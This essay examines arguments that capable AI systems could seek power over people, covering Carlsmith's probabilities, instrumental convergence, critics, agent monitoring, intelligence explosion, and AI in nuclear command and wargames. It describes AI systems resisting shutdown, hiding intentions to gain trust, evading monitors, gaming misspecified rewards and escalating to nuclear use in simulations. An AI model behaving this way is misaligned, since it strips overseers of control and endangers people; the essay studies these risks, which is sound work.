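AI systems might not need to be more capable than people to take control, but systems that were more capable might well take it. The classic argument is that highly capable AI systems would seek power over people by default, and would get it. According to this argument, they would do so even if they weren't hostile or conscious, as long as their goals differed from ours and they were good at pursuing them.

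### Six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and assigns a probability to each. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, that make plans and carry them out, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, doesn't qualify, because it plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board.

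This standard is well below superintelligence. A system that excelled at hacking and strategy could meet it even if it wrote poetry badly. Carlsmith deliberately set the standard low, and he accepts that some systems that meet it would be too weak to threaten anyone.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
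| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

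The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Whether anyone would build them

The obvious objection in 2021 was that the economy might not need AI that plans. Translating a letter or classifying a protein doesn't require planning, and companies might prefer many specialised tools to a few general agents. Carlsmith gave this some weight but thought planning would be useful for too many tasks for the economy to do without it, and that it might emerge in training even if nobody intended it.

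Events have mostly proved Carlsmith right on this point. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that AI agents already meet many of the conditions for dangerous planning.

How far ahead the agents plan is less clear. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no use for a scheme that would get it more computing power next year. Carlsmith sees little commercial reason to build systems that plan over unlimited periods. But people would pay for one that could help a company grow over the next five years, and that may be long enough for such a scheme to be useful.

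### Why a machine's goals might not match ours

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine would therefore not automatically work out what is worth doing and do it. If engineers build a program that tries to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it will get better at losing, but it won't decide that winning is a better goal.

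The thesis is plausible, but it is only about what is possible. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something picked at random from all possible goals. The argument therefore needs a reason to think training will go wrong.

Researchers usually give two reasons why an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The first is that developers may reward the wrong thing, because it is hard to specify what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and was penalised for each dry tomato it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. The second is that a system may learn the wrong goal. One agent trained to collect a coin ignored the coin once it had been moved. Another learned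 to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that such cases support the conclusion. Some misalignment is almost inevitable and quite harmless, such as a system slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care very little about whether it disempowered humanity, or care so much about something else that it did so anyway. The agents with the bucket and the keys were also very simple, whereas a language model can explain why collecting keys isn't the goal.

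Thorstad tested a famous example from Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that goal. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

This is a good answer to the old fear that a machine will take its orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that it will understand its orders and not care about them. A person can understand ethics and still commit fraud. GPT-4o's reply is evidence of what the model knew about human values, but only indirect evidence of what it would do with real power and something to gain.

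Carlsmith's 40% for this premise reflects similar doubts. He thought training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would reveal many of the problems. But a system might pretend to be better aligned than it was. A company might also see the problems and release a profitable system anyway.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot whose only goal is to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would, he argued, resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of these would help it play more chess.

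Bostrom argued that whatever an agent's ultimate goal is, it will probably be useful for the agent to survive, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and gain resources. He called this idea "instrumental convergence". Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals seek dominance because evolution made them compete to survive. AI has no such history, they argued, so intelligence alone would not give it a drive for power.

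LeCun is right that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and Bostrom would agree. But Omohundro's robot has no such desire and seeks power only as a means to playing chess. When Russell made this point in an online debate, LeCun replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have no reason to stay on after delivering it, and that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. That reply works only if designers can choose a machine's goals, and the premise about alignment is a reason to doubt that they can. LeCun favours designs in which engineers write the objectives and safeguards directly into the machine. The leading companies mostly train language models instead, and cannot simply write a goal into them.

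#### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to support instrumental convergence. For example, suppose a system can either shut down and stay in that state permanently, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to rank the four states by value, and shutdown ranks first in only 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the system does better by staying on. If staying on led to 99 states instead of three, the figure would be 99%.

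The theorems extend this to long sequences of choices. For most ways of assigning rewards to states, it is best to keep more options open, and shutting down removes nearly all of them.

Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland, which a system can enter but never leave. It contains many states in which the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three outside it, then by the same counting argument, the best state is in Dreamland for 75% of possible goals. A system with any of these goals does best by going to Dreamland and staying there.

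Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible system would see that nine ways of counting sheep are not much different from one. Thorstad prefers the second answer, but it undermines the argument from counting states. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, the number outside it may not matter either.

He also objects that counting possible goals doesn't show how likely each one is. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging that person's values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make a crime likely. People's upbringing makes some values much more likely than others, and a machine's training should do the same.

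#### Useful power and the pursuit of power

Even if power would be useful to a system, the system might not pursue it. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even fewer people would try to rule the world than would rob a bank. The argument for catastrophe assumes that systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that they would.

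Gallow uses decision theory to challenge the same step. He grants Bostrom a good deal, including that a superintelligence's desires might be more or less random, and asks whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than chance. With four options, for instance, a 26% chance of choosing one would count as a bias. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources. For example, a system that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

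Some philosophers reject even the bias towards keeping one's desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal once it has abandoned it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the system down early makes success less likely. The goal of buying the milk therefore gives the robot some reason to avoid being switched off on the way, though no reason to take over the shop.

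That seems right, but "some reason" may be a weak reason. The robot may also care about obeying its owner, and this could easily matter more to it than a late delivery. Carlsmith concedes that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now compares an AI system to an employee who could hack into the company's payment system. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how good her job is, how likely she is to be caught, how bad that would be, and what she thinks of stealing.

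Suppose a system rates its best legitimate option at 60, a successful grab for power at 100 and a failed one at 0. Trying to take power is then its better option only if the chance of success is above 60%. If it rates failure at −40, the chance must be above about 71%. If it also dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and so rates both outcomes 30 points lower, the chance must be above about 93%. People can therefore reduce the danger by improving a system's motives, making success harder or making legitimate options more attractive, and none of these has to be done perfectly.

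But a system that is almost certain to win has little to fear from failure, and with many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that it doesn't object to. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough for it to try to take control. Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about others. Given these criticisms, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to systems that people could probably defeat, but a better guide to systems that could easily defeat people.

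### Whether people could stop them

Carlsmith thinks power-seeking AI differs from other dangerous technology because it would be trying to gain power. A damaged nuclear reactor can contaminate a region for decades, but the contamination isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system might hide its intentions and behave well for years, because an early attempt to take control would give people a chance to correct it.

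He still thinks people might keep control. He expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the problem, before any failure does a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of humans losing power. Competition could get in the way, though, because if the safe way to build AI costs more or produces weaker systems, careful companies will fall behind careless ones.

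Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the argument is too quick to infer power from capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have far more of it than people did thousands of years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better technology and institutions. By the same reasoning, a brilliant machine with no money, equipment or permissions wouldn't have much power.

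They expect organisations to grant such permissions slowly, trusting a system with important tasks only after it has proved itself on unimportant ones. A system with judgement poor enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail long before then. People could also limit what each system can reach, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, all without first solving alignment.

A much better chess player usually wins, even though nobody can predict the moves. But even the best player in the world cannot win with only a king, because a king alone cannot give checkmate. Similarly, whether a cleverer machine would beat people depends partly on the resources it starts with.

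People are giving AI more ways to act, because an agent that can't act isn't very useful. Anthropic uses its own agents inside the company. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. People see about 50 of the most serious cases.

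This is much like the layered control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it may work well. But AI does nearly all the monitoring, so people's control depends on how reliable those monitors are. A good record would also be less reassuring if an agent were behaving well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better testing can address.

Their objection refutes the idea that intelligence automatically brings control, but the argument still holds if people give a system enough access or fail to stop it from acquiring that access. Time also matters, because testing systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones only works if the systems don't change too fast.

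### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, Good gave a reason to expect very fast change. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and he puts less emphasis on it than many earlier writers did. But an explosion would make several of his premises more likely. Warning shots would come too close together for people to learn from them, and one system might get so far ahead that nothing could restrain it.

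In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires extraordinary growth in intelligence. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In Bostrom's model, the same increase takes less than 18 months, and intelligence approaches infinity soon afterwards. Thorstad points out that growth of this kind tends to stop. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population was projected to become infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

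He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research, as each unit of research came to achieve about an eighteenth of what it once had. Better hardware also does not bring equal gains in intelligence. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but nobody thinks computers are 33 million times more intelligent.

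This is good evidence that progress gets harder, but an explosion could still happen if AI increased the amount of research fast enough. Suppose each improvement in AI doubles the speed of research, and the first one takes 12 months. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than 7. In theory, an endless series of improvements would fit into four years. If each one instead needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows down.

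The drugs that researchers developed did not then do research themselves, so Thorstad's examples don't settle which of these two cases AI resembles. In practice, even the faster series would run into limits, such as the supply of chips and the time needed to run experiments.

### What AI already does in AI research

In 2026, companies began to publish figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's measures in September. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

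OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

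Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. People still supplied most of the central ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

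AI can do a large share of the work without making it much faster. Suppose AI did 26% of a project instantly and had no effect on the rest. The project would still take 74% as long, so it would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, but the parts that AI does badly still limit the overall speed. OpenAI expects this too, and names computing power as another possible limit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

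The best test is whether AI itself is improving faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models have gained 16.4 points a year on an index of model capabilities since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The first figure is about 17% higher, but the two cover different periods and use different versions of the index. The difference is consistent with a modest acceleration but far from an explosion.

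The figures weaken the sceptical claim that AI improving AI is only a thought experiment, but they don't refute Thorstad, who doubts that growth could accelerate for long enough to leave people far behind. A talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI could still improve itself enough to matter for safety within a short time. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. People could lose the time they need for testing long before intelligence increased a thousandfold.

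Self-improvement could also make alignment harder. If a system with a slight flaw helps train its successor, the successor may inherit the flaw or make it worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's worry that such flaws could grow "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

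### The case for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest claim, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know when this will happen, and they want governments to prevent it.

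Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern model until its behaviour improves, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody fully understands the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes. Our ancestors' taste for sweet food helped them get enough energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without providing calories. They think a superintelligence would likewise end up with strange goals only loosely connected to its training, and that very few of those goals would involve keeping people alive.

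It would then use the world's matter and energy for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect, like the ants in Hawking's flooded valley. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, just as a chess beginner can't say how a grandmaster will win. They think that engineers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but that the methods that work on those would have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone.

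The point about one try is the most persuasive part, because it explains why years of good behaviour might not be reassuring. The analogy with evolution is less persuasive, because developers can inspect a model's motives partway through and change course, though imperfectly, which evolution couldn't do with people. Carlsmith makes the related point that people control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

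He also doubts that the first superintelligence would suddenly appear in a world like today's, because people could already be using somewhat weaker AI systems to improve security. Those systems would help only if people could trust them, but their use makes it less likely that the outcome would depend on a single try in an unprepared world.

It is hard to be nearly certain of a conclusion that depends on several separate premises. With four premises, each has to be nearly 99% likely for the conclusion to be 95% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the premises aren't really separate, because once a superintelligence has the wrong goals, the rest follows almost automatically. This may be right for a machine that could beat everyone else combined. But then the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the machine's goals would be wrong and whether it would face any serious opposition,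 and the case for near-certainty is weakest on those two points.

### How much the numbers can bear

Carlsmith assigns a probability of 95% to his last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis gives little support to one possible objection, that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to value the right things and so bring about a good future. Carlsmith allows that people might someday choose to share power with AI, and that AI systems might have moral claims of their own. He is concerned about systems that take power before people have understood the choice.

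Since the estimate is a product, it moves a good deal when the premises do:

| Change to Carlsmith's 2021 figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| People certainly can build such systems and have strong incentives to | 9.9% |
| Alignment is much harder, and damage grows to full disempowerment: 10% each instead of 40% | 0.3% |
| The same two premises: 80% each | 21% |

The second row is close to the present situation. Agents already do research at leading companies, so it would be odd to give the first two premises much less than 100%, and that change alone nearly doubles the estimate. The last two rows differ by a factor of 64, yet informed people hold both views. Someone persuaded by Thorstad and by Narayanan and Kapoor might choose the lower figures, while someone half convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares might choose the higher ones. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results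 from about 1% to about 40%.

Breaking an argument into steps can also mislead. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so adding premises usually lowers the result. Six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%. A catastrophe could also happen without all six being true, for instance if a system that fell short of Carlsmith's definition sought power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

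More evidence could narrow the range, but the evidence so far has done little to settle the two most important premises. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak experimental evidence does not refute the theory, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. This defence is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test before such systems exist.

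## Whether an AI could start a nuclear war

Controlling nuclear missiles, deciding to use them and firing them are separate steps, although one machine does all three in *The Terminator*. An AI system could contribute to a nuclear war in at least five ways, which differ in who loses control and in how capable the system must be.

| Scenario | Who loses control, and of what? | Must the AI exceed human ability? |
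|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes launch systems | A state loses control of its weapons, and nobody controls the AI unless a person is directing it | Probably, at hacking or manipulating people |
| A state delegates the launch decision to a machine | The state gives up control in advance, but can take it back until the machine fires | No |
| A false warning misleads commanders | Nobody, strictly speaking: commanders can still stop the weapons and the warning system, but they act on a false picture | No |
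| AI advice pushes leaders to escalate | Nobody formally, but leaders who stop judging the advice have lost control in practice | No |
| An AI deceives states into war | States keep command of their weapons, and whether anyone controls the AI depends on who set it to work | Not to cause a scare, but perhaps to cause a war |

### From warning to launch

A launch order is the last step in a long process. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, notes that leaders might have weeks to decide in one crisis and minutes in another.

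Leaders have the least time to decide if they want to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars later pick up the missiles. Officers judge whether the attack is real and call the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the president chooses one of the prepared options, officers confirm the president's identity with a code and send the order to the crews, who authenticate it and turn their keys. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

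### Seizing the weapons

To fire a missile without permission, an AI system would have to forge a valid order or take over the equipment that carries orders out. A forged order would have to get past human crews, and the equipment is difficult to take over because it is old and isolated. Part of the American command system ran on eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

This protection is getting weaker. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United States is updating its nuclear command and communications, and some proposals would bring in commercial systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy to link nuclear command to a joint system in which AI organises and analyses information from all the armed services. Each new connection is useful to commanders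 but also gives an intruder another way into the system.

To seize a nuclear arsenal, an AI system would have to be a better hacker than any known so far, or extraordinarily good at manipulating the people who guard the weapons. It wouldn't need to be superintelligent, but it would need a reason to start a nuclear war. War would be a bad plan for most goals, because it would wreck the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AI systems depend on. A system that wanted power over people could probably get more of it by threatening to launch than by launching.

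### Handing over the decision

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response, so they had engineers build Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985.

Accounts of Perimeter differ in detail, but most agree on the outline. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation. If the sensors detected such signs and the system had lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said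 in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

Perimeter followed a short list of conditions, and even a fully automatic version would have needed little more, so a machine doesn't need intelligence to be given control of a launch. The Soviet leaders had not lost control of Perimeter in any ordinary sense, since they chose the conditions, could leave it switched off and left the last step to people. With a fully automatic version, they would have lost control once it made a mistake.

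AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to AI. Such a system would have to withstand false data from enemies, which engineers have found very hard to achieve, and there are no past nuclear wars to provide training data. The military need is also small. Commanders want AI for finding thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets that planners chose long ago. Above all, political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders would face a public outcry, and autocrats are even less willing to share power.

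The argument is convincing for a leader who expects to be alive and reachable, but weaker for one who expects to be dead. President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, and Perimeter was a response to the same fear. Both arrangements passed the decision to people rather than machines, but they show that leaders will delegate it in advance if the alternative seems to be no retaliation.

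Some strategists think that automation would make war less likely. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system. An enemy who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. Perimeter might also have calmed Soviet leaders. A leader who doubted an alarm could wait, knowing that the missiles would still be launched if the alarm proved true.

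But a system like this also adds a way for war to start by accident. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 5%. Submarines already offer much of the benefit without that risk, because an attacker can't find them all. The Soviet Union also didn't tell the Americans about Perimeter, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could hardly deter anyone.

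### A false warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. He later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about 50%. Investigators found that the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

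*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the episode as evidence that human judgement matters. It is good evidence, though people sometimes exaggerate it. Petrov could not have launched anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet relations with the United States were at their worst in years, and if Petrov had confidently reported an attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide.

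Nobody had lost control of the satellites or the missiles. The failure was in sensing, the first step of the control loop, and it needed no intelligence. Better software would reduce such errors, but less than one might expect. Suppose that an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, that the warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Then the chance that a given alarm is real is

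0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

If engineers make false alarms ten times rarer, the share of alarms that are real rises to only about 9%. An officer who has seen only one alarm in a career may well think it is more likely than that to be real.

Petrov's rule about the number of missiles would not have helped on 9 November 1979, when American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers discovered the error when they checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In both cases people were safe because they could compare independent sources. An AI system that merged every sensor into one assessment might usually be more accurate, but it would prevent that comparison unless its designers kept the raw data accessible.

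Shanahan's main concern extends beyond the warning system to the other systems that inform nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary intelligence systems feed into them. An error could spread from one system to the next, and automation bias makes people less likely to catch it. Leaders may not know that AI helped produce the information they are given. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear planning.

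It is hard to find out how much AI is already used in nuclear command systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists five months later took it for granted that AI was already in some parts of them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, says only that militaries are "potentially" integrating it there. But *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate it. AI Frontiers cites a study of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

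Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "AI in nuclear command", which could include both software that predicts when a part will wear out and software that advises a president. The federation's specialists listed eight kinds of use, from weapons research to directing the forces, and thought the risks varied greatly. They thought some uses were likely to reduce risk, such as maintenance, verifying treaties and finding security flaws before an enemy does.

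### Less time and fewer safe weapons

AI could also make war more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide how to respond to an attack, even if no one receives a false warning or bad advice. According to AI Frontiers, it helps new gliding weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so leaders detect them later and may have less than ten minutes to decide. Missiles from a submarine close to the coast could already cut the time sharply, but these weapons would extend the problem to more places and more crises.

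Time has often been a safeguard. Some of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came in the first few days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to think better of them. One of the federation's panellists said that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomats can talk while nothing irreversible happens. In principle, AI could create more time. If it cut analysis of a warning from five minutes to one, a president could have four more minutes to think, but only if the armed forces used the time saved for deliberation rather than for a faster response.

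Shanahan considers it especially destabilising if AI lets one state track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers. States count on these weapons surviving a first strike. If a state's leaders think they could lose them all, they have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Humans would make every decision in the resulting war, which could happen even if the tracking didn't work, as long as the other side believed it did.

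### Advice that escalates

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models do in imaginary crises. Eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a copy could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

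All five models escalated at some point, often suddenly. Those whose developers had trained them to be safe rarely used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, where no country had attacked another, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them, while nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. Because a run contained hundreds of actions, that was an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per run. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time and once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it."

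These models are now long out of date. In early 2026 Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game also simulated accidents by giving nuclear-level moves a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended.

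At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme move that an accident escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

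The 95% figure is a share of games, so AI Frontiers repeats a common misreading when it says that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. An average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of being a nuclear attack, 96% of games would include at least one.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that made the more extreme move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made concessions would therefore tend to lose, and no one suffered the effects of the simulated war. This makes it much less surprising that the models never gave way. The rules don't explain everything, though, since GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines and lost all of those it played against the other models.

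#### How much the set-up matters

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got very different results by asking models for advice instead of staging a contest. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, with real countries in the main role, and asked each version five times. In the half of the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22% of answers.

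*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. That side was told to win and could not suffer retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time in every scenario and language. When Jensen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, it was among the models that almost never recommended nuclear use. Neither result is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 would start a nuclear war.

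The language a model works in can also affect whether it launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game easily, it launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese, where it often brought up the moral consequences of a launch. Most of the models that launched nearly every time in English also did so in Japanese.

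#### From simulated leaders to real ones

The models were writing text in a game, so their choices don't show what a president would do when deciding whether family, friends and millions of strangers live. Payne suggests that the reluctance to use nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which models would not feel. He also allows that the historical record may make people look more restrained than they are. States have had nuclear weapons for some 80 years and have never used them in a crisis between great powers, but that is a small sample, and luck may have played a part.

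The experiments also do not show that models are more warlike than people. Rivera and colleagues point out that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts would have disagreed among themselves anyway.

The experiments are better evidence about the advice models give. Jensen and colleagues collected five answers to each escalation prompt, and all five agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce the opposite. The answers also varied by country. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

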